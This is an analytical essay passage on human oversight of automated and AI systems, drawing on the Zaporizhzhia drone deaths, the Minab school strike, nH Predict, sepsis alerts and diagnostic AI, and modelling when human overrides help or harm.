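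There is more physical evidence about an attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. New York Times reporters later saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed a small Nvidia computer inside each. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that they were Jetson Orins, civilian modules that cost a few hundred dollars.

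The claim that no pilot was in control comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They say the drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and that the fatal drone's group of about six transmitted no radio signals. They also say that unencrypted data on a module contained terrain images and code listing the kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. From this they infer that operators sent the drone to the petrol station and that it was to select a final target there, probably a propane tank.

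Ukraine is a party to the war, and Meduza points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The missing antennas are still strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but weaker evidence that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly to a fixed point. This drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached the tanks, so it may never have selected a target.

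Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. A pilot with a working link might have saved them by steering around the building or turning away on seeing people. But the operators had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and a pilot with the same orders might have attacked anyway.

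Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that jamming reduces human control "to an illusion", and that nobody can verify what such drones saw or targeted, even afterwards. His claim about verification goes too far, because investigators in Zaporizhzhia apparently learned a good deal from the wreckage. But he is right that once the link is lost, people can influence the attack only through what they decided before launch. Wood disagrees with him on the separate question of whether such decisions can be enough.

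### Weapons that a person can call back

Many weapons without AI are impossible to recall. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, and the United States cannot recall or destroy its land-based nuclear missiles after launch, but a bomber crew can turn around until they release their weapons. Operators can redirect or call off some newer weapons even after launch. The US Navy says it can redirect its newer Tomahawk cruise missiles to another target by satellite during flight. AeroVironment, which makes the small Switchblade attack drone, advertises that an operator can call off its attack shortly before impact. Both weapons depend on a communications link, so jamming can prevent operators from intervening.

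How much the loss of recall matters depends partly on how long the weapon is in flight. Suppose bystanders arrive at a target at random, on average once an hour. The chance that at least one arrives within t minutes is

P = 1 − e^(−t/60)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. For a bomb that falls for 30 seconds, the chance is about 0.8 percent. For a drone that flies for 20 minutes without contact, it is about 28 percent. The person who released the bomb also chose the exact point it would hit, whereas a drone like those in Kokhanovskyy's account selects its target at the end of the flight, when nobody can object. An armed force that compares such a drone to an artillery shell, on the grounds that neither can be recalled, overlooks both differences.

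### When switching the system off is unsafe

A person can have a working off switch and still be unable to use it safely. Most people with an insulin pump take no long-acting insulin, because the pump supplies a steady trickle of the fast-acting kind. If the pump stops for several hours and they don't inject insulin themselves, acid can build up in their blood, a dangerous condition called ketoacidosis. One closed-loop user in the trial by Brown and colleagues developed ketoacidosis after the tubing failed. Turning off a faulty pump is therefore safe only for someone who has a syringe or an insulin pen and knows how much to inject.

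Hospitals can become dependent on software in the same way. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locks computers and demands payment, spread through Britain's National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) compared that week with normal activity. Infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients per day, with planned admissions down 9 percent and emergency admissions down 4 percent. The study found no difference in mortality, but it counted only deaths in emergency departments.

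*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023), a study of American hospitals, is more worrying. It estimated that among older patients already in hospital when a ransomware attack began, deaths in hospital rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. Both studies concern ordinary hospital computers, not AI, and an attack without warning is harder to manage than a planned shutdown. But they show that losing software can harm patients even when doctors and nurses are still at work.

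Written backup procedures help only if staff can carry them out. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) analysed 76 safety reports from periods when electronic records were unavailable. In about 46 percent of the reports, staff had not followed the backup procedures or had none to follow. The reports cover only cases where someone noticed a safety problem, so they cannot show how often backup procedures fail overall.

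AI could deepen this dependence by reducing the number of people a hospital employs. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support cut reading work by 44 percent. Suppose a clinic that reads 1,000 examinations a week responds by cutting its radiologists from ten to six. If the clinic later finds a fault in the AI and switches it off, six radiologists working at the old pace can read only 600 examinations a week, and after four weeks 1,600 women are waiting for a result. The clinic may reasonably decide that using a system that misses some cancers is less dangerous than the delay. With ten radiologists, it would have switched the AI off for the same fault.

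The same could happen in a military headquarters that has reassigned the analysts who once compiled targets by hand. If the commander learns that the targeting software is using old phone data, switching it off would stop the bad recommendations but might also leave the force unable to find the launchers firing at it.

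## Having the authority and support to say no

A hospital or an army can leave a system easy to overrule and still discourage people from overruling it. Someone who does may miss a productivity target, have to justify the decision in writing, argue with a superior, or take the blame if the system turns out to have been right.

Suppose a reviewer considers only her own interests and believes with probability p that a recommendation is wrong. If she follows it and it is wrong, she takes blame worth F. If she overrides it, she always spends c on paperwork and explanations, and she takes blame worth R if the recommendation was right. Overriding is cheaper for her when p × F is greater than c + (1 − p) × R, which means

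p > (c + R) ÷ (F + R)

If a reviewer faces a penalty of 10 for either wrongly approving or wrongly overriding an AI system's decision, and overriding takes no effort, she overrides whenever she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. If the effort of overriding is equivalent to a penalty of 2, she has to be more than 60 percent sure that the system is wrong. If her employer also accepts "I followed the system" as an excuse, reducing the penalty for a wrong approval to 4, she has to be about 86 percent sure. If that penalty falls below the effort of overriding, she never overrides, even when she is certain. Most doctors and officers also care about the patient or the people near the target, which lowers the threshold but leaves them to carry the burden of the organisation's safety checks themselves.

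### A target tied to the prediction

Many older Americans receive Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, through a private insurer. After leaving hospital, some need weeks of nursing and therapy in a rehabilitation facility, and the insurer pays for as long as it considers the care necessary. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, has managed such care with a tool called nH Predict. The tool predicts how long a patient will stay by comparing their age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with the records of about six million earlier patients.

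In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the predicted length, and later within 1 percent. Employees who strayed from the prediction risked discipline or dismissal, according to the report, which drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to the average of a whole caseload, staff had slightly more flexibility. A case manager with 30 such patients would have six days to spare in total, and one patient who needed an extra week would use them up. A target like this also makes the records unreliable evidence of the tool's accuracy, because if staff keep stays within 1 percent of the prediction, nH Predict will look almost perfectly accurate whatever the patients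 needed.

UnitedHealth says that it decides coverage using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, not nH Predict. It describes the tool as a guide that helps it tell families and facilities what care a patient may need. Even if that is right, the alleged target would have given the staff who followed each patient's progress a reason to present the patient as ready to leave on the predicted day.

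The families of two patients who had died sued the company in a federal court in Minnesota that month. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care over the following year. The plaintiffs also allege that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 percent, because patients who appeal a denial win about nine times in ten. But they say only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those reversals are weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

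In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. He dismissed the other claims, finding that federal Medicare law overrides them. The ruling moved the case towards discovery, in which each side has to hand over documents. These could show how managers used the target and how often staff departed from the prediction.

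A Senate subcommittee's staff reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, refused 10.9 percent of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The company was automating parts of its review during those years, but the rise alone does not show that nH Predict caused it or that the additional refusals were wrong.

### Nurses who need permission to disagree

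In June 2023 Lisa Bannon described in The Wall Street Journal how a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California received an alert that her patient might have sepsis. The nurse thought the alert was wrong, because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood results. Hospital rules let her override the alert only with a doctor's approval, and she could face discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the blood sample that the protocol required, and the patient did not have sepsis.

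Bannon also reported a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in their patients' interest. Of these nurses, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 34 percent said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31 percent said they could not override it at all. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and nurses with a bad experience may have been more willing to answer, so the survey is poor evidence of how common the problem is. But it suggests nurses' formal authority to override algorithms varies a great deal between hospitals.

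A hospital can have a good reason to restrict overrides, because a patient may die if a nurse wrongly dismisses a sepsis alert, whereas an unnecessary blood test usually does little harm. But requiring a doctor to approve overrides protects patients only if the doctor answers quickly and considers the nurse's reasons. Otherwise, it mostly makes it harder for nurses to act on their disagreement.

Two older experiments on doctors' orders show how much rank and support can matter. In 1966, Hofling and colleagues had a man posing as a doctor telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one set out to give it before a researcher stopped them. When Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977, the nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. Because both conditions changed, the effect of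 knowing the drug can't be separated from the effect of having someone to ask. A nurse who receives an AI recommendation while working alone at night may lack both the knowledge to question it and a colleague to consult.

### Liability for following or rejecting advice

Doctors may also fear that a court will hold it against them if they override an AI. In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in the medical journal JAMA in 2019 that this makes it safest for doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. If the AI recommends something unusual, a doctor who follows it and harms the patient has departed from the standard, while a doctor who ignores it can cite the standard as a defence.

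Potential jurors seem to judge somewhat differently. In a 2021 experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, about 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose and harmed the patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not improve their judgment of the doctor in the same way.

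In a 2025 study, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 56 percent sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and 73 percent did when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50 percent sided with the patient, but the drop from 56 percent could be due to chance. A radiologist who overrides a correct AI therefore faces more blame than one who works without AI, but agreeing with a mistaken AI gives no clear protection.

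The participants read short descriptions online, without hearing from a judge or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The radiologist experiment also covered only missed diagnoses, so it can't show how people would judge a doctor who followed a false alarm and ordered a harmful biopsy. Still, a radiologist who expects such reactions has a reason to order another scan whenever the AI marks something, even if she is fairly sure the mark is wrong.

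### How the Minab school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, puts the death toll at 157 to 168 and has identified 123 children among the dead. Iranian state media report 182 deaths.

The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards navy base, and its building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) reports that the images also show three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, still labelled the building as military.

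An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

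Officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, created the strike coordinates from the DIA's outdated data. The software they used to develop targets had automatic warnings that old intelligence needed rechecking. Harici, a Turkish news site, reports that a target could be added to the strike list only with a senior officer's approval.

CNN reported in July 2026 that senior commanders had bypassed these warnings. In Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike. The sources are anonymous, and the military has not published records that would confirm their account. If their account is accurate, someone with the authority to hold the target back had a warning on the screen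 that gave them a reason to do so.

Other checks could have exposed the error. Reviewers normally recheck each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and they can request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if a target looks suspicious. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* notes that a legal review based on the DIA's label would have repeated the mistake. A pharmacist who checks a dose against the same wrong weight the doctor used would miss the error in the same way.

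Three missiles hit the compound. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second missile struck. Just Security says investigators must establish whether anyone reassessed the target between strikes or whether planners had programmed all three in advance.

By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had concluded that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a targeting mistake based on outdated data. A general from outside Central Command then led an independent investigation and submitted a report in April. Central Command kept the report, and a US official told CNN that the delay was because further failures going back years had to be examined. Lawmakers called for the findings to be published in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had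 still not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

The secrecy may also have kept other officers from learning from the mistake. Cohen's sources say Central Command let only a handful of officers see what interviews with those involved had revealed, while commanders were still launching strikes. They also say that by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official disputed that this was an omission, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace the review.

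### Fewer people whose job is to object

After strikes that killed civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon built up a staff to prevent such harm. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that it hired about 166 people for this work under the Biden administration. These staff helped commanders confirm that targets were military sites, drew up lists of places not to strike, such as schools, and suggested smaller weapons where civilians lived nearby. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these programmes sharply after taking office in 2025. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) cites a US official who said that Central Command had only one staffer left for this work, and that military commands were paying for such analysts out of their own budgets.

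One person could not have checked all of the first day's targets in a day, even at five minutes each. Much of the checking could have taken place before the war, and nobody has shown that a full team would have examined this particular building. But it was the team's job to check whether an old military site was still in military use.

These specialists also had a different incentive from the officers who had to fill the strike list. Removing a target leaves an officer with one fewer to show his commander, but it is part of the job for a specialist in preventing civilian harm. If such posts are cut, every officer keeps the formal right to object, but the people with the least to lose by objecting are gone.

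### Human error or a process that hid it

Officials briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they saw as a human error common in wartime. A similar error happened in 1999, long before today's AI, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified the building.

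Albergotti gives further reasons to believe the officials. The base would have been on a list of fixed targets that the military had compiled over decades, and the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. He argues that AI might even have prevented the strike, because an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school.

Völkerrechtsblog objects that "human error" is too narrow a description, because the software may have shaped what people saw before they made the final decision. Just Security suggests that if Maven, the military's targeting software, imported the DIA's old label without checking it, the software did not create the error but may have given it "a false aura of analytical confidence". Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often came from false assumptions that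 nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies existing military tasks.

Officials and critics could both be right, because officials are mainly explaining where the wrong label came from, while critics are mainly explaining why nobody corrected it. But the reports about bypassed warnings complicate the critics' case. If the software displayed a correct warning and commanders disregarded it, then at that step they trusted the old intelligence, or accepted the risk that it was wrong, rather than trusting the software too much.

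Those reports support the critics' concern about speed. A commander who has promised a long list of targets for the first day has a strong reason not to send any back, and that reason grows stronger as more targets carry a warning. According to Common Dreams, the law professor Adil Haque noted that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than a decade old. If hundreds of them carried the same warning, it would have done little to distinguish the school from the other targets, much as a doctor learns little from the fifteenth drug alert of the night.

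The public still does not know whether Maven proposed or ranked the school building as a target, or whether anyone relied on its output when approving the strike. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not establish that the school was among them. Publishing the investigation might not answer these questions, because a US military spokesperson, asked about a strike in 2024, told Airwars that the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning.

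### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. The operators thought a valve had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but this showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

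The idea applies only when a person had little control and also took the blame. So far, the nH Predict case meets only the first condition. If the allegations are true, case managers had little freedom to depart from the prediction and risked punishment for using their judgement. But that is different from being blamed for a patient's harm, and the families sued the companies, not the case managers.

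The doctor treating such a patient is more exposed to liability. In *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), a surgeon had asked for a patient to stay in hospital for eight more days after an operation on her blood vessels. California's public insurance programme approved four. She went home and later lost her leg. The appeal court held that the programme was not liable, and said that a doctor who accepts a payer's limit without protest, against his own medical judgement, remains responsible for the patient. It added that payers can be liable for defects in how they control costs. The case did not involve an algorithm, but the court's reasoning about doctors could leave one answerable for a discharge date that an insurer's software had set in practice.

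Whether Elish's description fits Minab depends on whom the military eventually blames. Senior commanders reportedly decided to bypass the warnings, and they had more control over the strike list than almost anyone, so holding them responsible would be ordinary accountability. Elish's description would fit if the military instead punished a junior analyst who had failed to update one of thousands of entries in a database that could not receive the 2019 note.

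Military law may make that outcome easier to reach. Just Security calls dereliction of duty the most realistic charge because it does not require proof that anyone meant to hit a school. Prosecutors would still have to tie the failure to a specific person, which is probably easier for a missed update than for years of neglected databases. Under international rules, commanders would be criminally responsible only if they knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The warnings CNN described were about the age of the intelligence and apparently did not mention a school, so even they may not meet that standard.

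An army can also blame its software, which protects its commanders much as blaming an analyst protects the software. Crootof expects people to be tempted to blame the technology if investigators confirm that AI played a role, but thinks this would be a mistake because the Pentagon chose how it selects targets.

### Oversight as a symbol

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues made a similar complaint about hospitals in The Lancet in June 2026. They argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review of medical AI to quick approvals that are "symbolic rather than substantive". In the summary quoted in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), they say that current rules place responsibility on individual clinicians while obscuring the role of institutions. They add that the rules treat a single reviewer as neutral, although one person can miss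 harms to particular groups of patients. They also say that constant human review is unrealistic where clinicians have very large patient loads.

The article is a Viewpoint, which argues a position and does not measure how often review fails. Calling review "symbolic" in every setting is too strong. The intensive-care physicians in Festor and colleagues' simulation said they would stop most of the unsafe treatments, but they had no manager counting how often they disagreed with the AI.

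Abulibdeh and colleagues want communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and they want legal responsibility to shift from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI. That shift would give a hospital a financial reason to make it easy for clinicians to override the software when they have good reason. But a hospital that has to pay for its doctors' mistakes may also decide that overrides are the hardest mistakes to defend in court, and require a senior colleague's signature for each override.

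## When human overrides help and when they do harm

A hospital may be right to require a senior colleague's signature for each override. If a system is more accurate than the people who use it, many of their overrides will replace a correct decision with a wrong one. Protecting their ability to override would then lead to more deaths, and losing it might do no harm.

Whether human overrides help depends more on how often they are right, and how much harm they do when they are wrong, than on whether the person is more accurate than the system. A radiologist who is less accurate than the software overall can still improve its results if she overrules it only on the kinds of image it handles badly.

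### The break-even condition

Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, r the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and w the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Let H be the harm that each correction avoids and h the harm that each wrong override causes. Her overrides help on balance when

e × r × H > (1 − e) × w × h

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A human reviewer catches 40 percent of the errors and wrongly overturns 3 percent of the correct decisions. She corrects 20 errors but introduces about 28, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to about 58. She adds more errors than she removes because there are 19 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones. If every error does equal harm, overrides reduce harm only when more than half of them are right, and here only about 41 percent are.

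The answer can change if missed errors do more harm than wrong overrides. If the system's errors are missed cases of sepsis and the reviewer's are unnecessary blood tests, she may do a lot of good. If a missed error does three times as much harm as a wrong override, she prevents 60 units of harm and causes about 28. She breaks even when it does about 1.4 times as much.

That ratio rises steeply as the system improves. The table holds the reviewer's two rates constant, which favors her, because people may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

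| System's errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors she fixes | Correct decisions she spoils | How many times more harmful a missed error must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 20 | 28 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 30 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 30 | 75 |

The condition assumes that the reviewer replaces each error she catches with a correct decision. This is true when there are only two options, such as operating or not operating. But a doctor who rejects a wrong dose may choose another wrong one. If the reviewer in the first example finds the right replacement only 70 percent of the time, she fixes 14 decisions instead of 20. She then does more good than harm only if missed errors are more than about twice as harmful as wrong overrides.

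In Festor and colleagues' intensive-care simulation, physicians stopped 83 percent of unsafe treatments and 29 percent of safe ones. At those rates, if 5 percent of an AI's recommendations were unsafe, physicians would stop about 41 unsafe treatments and 275 safe ones per 1,000 recommendations. These overrides would help overall only if an unsafe treatment did nearly seven times as much harm as stopping a safe one. That is easy to believe for doses as extreme as those in the simulation, since a physician who stops a safe treatment can still choose a reasonable dose herself.

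### AI compared with physicians working alone

AI can now diagnose difficult cases much more accurately than physicians. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. In this system, a language model plays a panel of doctors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system reached the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians reached it in 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and in 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

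*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the test works. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions or orders medical tests. Another language model has the case file and reveals only the information requested. If the published case does not mention a medical test that was ordered, this model invents a plausible result. The physician or AI then gives one final diagnosis, which counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

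This test is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam, but it puts the physicians at a disadvantage. They were generalists working alone on cases they would normally refer to someone else, and Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the study did not include specialists working together. The study also did not measure whether patients would have done better. Another 2026 Science study used some real emergency department cases, and OpenAI's o1 language model also outperformed physicians in that study, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

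The Microsoft study compared AI with physicians but did not test overrides, because the physicians never saw the AI's answers. As a rough estimate, if the AI and the physicians made unrelated mistakes, a physician who could always tell whose answer was right would raise the AI's score on the hard cases from 83 to about 89 percent. A physician who always chose her own answer would lower it to 36 percent. The possible gain is probably smaller than six points, because some cases are hard for both.

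Microsoft next plans to test the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system will help sort patients in emergency waiting rooms by urgency. Researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments, so this study may not show what physicians do with the AI's advice either.

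### What happens when people have the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) comes closer to testing overrides. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper reports differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

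On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. When the AI was the stronger of the two, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. When the person was stronger, the combination did better than the person alone, by 0.46.

One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. By departing from the AI's answers, people therefore added a net four errors per 100 reviews but removed a net 17 per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to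 trust themselves.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and many of the participants were students or online workers. AI has since become much stronger, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel reviews. But a hospital can choose the better of human and AI only if it knows which is better for its own patients. The average also hides large differences between tasks. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the work, and they found a small gain that could be due to chance.

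The experiment in which dermatologists mostly kept their own answers shows how many errors overriding can cause in medicine. In 1,953 ratings, the dermatologist's first answer and the AI's differed and one of them was right. The AI was right in 1,384 of these and the dermatologist in 569. The dermatologists' final answers were right in 626, which is 57 more than if they had ignored the AI and 758 fewer than if they had always followed it.

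Average results may also be a poor guide to how well an individual reviewer overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10 percent did better. Bail decisions differ from diagnoses, but if doctors vary as much, a hospital could lose its best overrides by restricting all doctors' overrides equally.

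### Physicians who changed their minds

Physicians can also answer much more accurately with advice they are free to reject. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest pain and asked four questions about what to do. After answering each question, they saw or requested advice from GPT-4 and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent among physicians who saw a white male patient and from 63 to 80 percent among those who saw a Black female patient.

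The trial randomly assigned physicians to one of the two patients, but it did not randomly assign whether they received advice. It measured improvement by comparing their answers before and after the advice, so some of the improvement may have come from considering the case a second time. GPT-4 also received a written description of the heart tracing that stated a subtle abnormality, while physicians had to find it in the image. The researchers doubt that this mattered much. The trial shows that physicians will accept useful advice, but it does not show that their freedom to reject it improved the results. Goh and colleagues cite two earlier trials in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone.

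Some physicians reject advice even when it is right. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed chest X-rays to 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments. Some of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. In 339 readings of subtle cases, doctors missed the pneumothorax before the AI marked it correctly. They then chose to order a CT scan in 211 of these readings but not in the other 128. If all 128 count as overrides, doctors wrongly rejected 38 percent of the corrections, but some may have accepted the diagnosis and seen no need for a scan. The study used no incorrect AI output, so it could not measure how many errors the same caution would have prevented.

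### Why breast screening still has radiologists

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together in routine care is MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial in which AI support raised sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Besides giving advice, the AI sent each examination to one radiologist, or to two if the risk looked high, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other.

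MASAI had no group in which AI read the images alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many. AI with one radiologist therefore found about 6 percent more cancers than AI alone, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the radiologist may have added little to detection.

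AI's advantage in experiments can also shrink in real screening. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from European breast radiologists, notes that AI beat radiologists in studies where they read selected test images. When researchers compared AI's results with the decisions radiologists had made in earlier routine screening, the two performed about equally. The large differences in Microsoft's study might also shrink once the system is used with ordinary patients.

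Radiologists with AI also do better than radiologists alone in larger screening programmes. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled no more women for further tests, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. This is good evidence for giving radiologists AI, but the case for keeping radiologists involved depends more on what they do when the AI fails.

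### Automatic missile defence

In missile defence, a slow reviewer can be worse than none. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in less than seven seconds. A sailor who has to approve each shot will sometimes approve a justified one too late, which does the same harm as wrongly overriding the system. Navies therefore have close-in guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can fire automatically once the crew has switched on that mode.

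Suppose a land-based battery faces 98 missiles, and its system also mistakes two friendly aircraft for missiles. Requiring the crew's approval saves one of the aircraft and the two people aboard, but it also lets through five missiles that kill ten people each, or fifty in total.

The balance is different when there are few missiles and many aircraft. With nine missiles and four misidentified aircraft, a crew that caught half the misidentifications would save four people. If it let missiles through at the same rate as before, they would kill between four and five people. If one of the aircraft it saved was an airliner with 290 people aboard, like the one USS Vincennes shot down, approval would be far better than automatic fire. A crew therefore needs to be able to switch between the two modes as the threat changes.

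The Vincennes case also partly supports automation. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, and a machine would not have misread that data as the crew did. But a climbing aircraft can still be hostile, and an automatic system with overly broad rules might also have fired.

### Could machines kill fewer civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A machine does not have to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until it is surer of its target, and it does not act out of fear or revenge. Arkin cites a 2006 American survey in which about one in ten soldiers and Marines in Iraq said they had mistreated civilians.

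The strike on a school in Minab gives this argument some support. Commanders reportedly bypassed the software's warnings that old intelligence needed rechecking. If so, the software was right at that step, and people overrode it with terrible results. But the warnings only called for people to recheck the intelligence. A machine that approved the strike by itself, using the same outdated label, would also have hit the school.

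Arkin's argument is about what future machines could do, and nobody can yet test it with the break-even condition. Armed forces have apparently not published how many wrong targets their reviewers stop or how many correct ones they reject. Both numbers matter, because an officer who wrongly refuses to strike a missile launcher may allow it to be used to kill people elsewhere.

### When conditions change

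A system's accuracy in tests is a poor guide to its accuracy on cases unlike those in the tests. Suppose the system in the first example makes 300 errors per 1,000 decisions instead of 50 because a new disease or a new kind of enemy vehicle has appeared. The same reviewer now corrects 120 wrong decisions and overturns 21 right ones. Overall, she adds about 8 errors per 1,000 decisions in normal conditions but removes 99 in the new ones. If all errors do equal harm, she is worth keeping if the new conditions make up more than about 8 percent of the work.

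An AI system can change even when the setting it is used in stays the same. Goh and colleagues repeated one of their chest pain questions with a May 2024 version of ChatGPT. It sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days, whereas the version in the trial had correctly recommended sending the patient to the emergency department.

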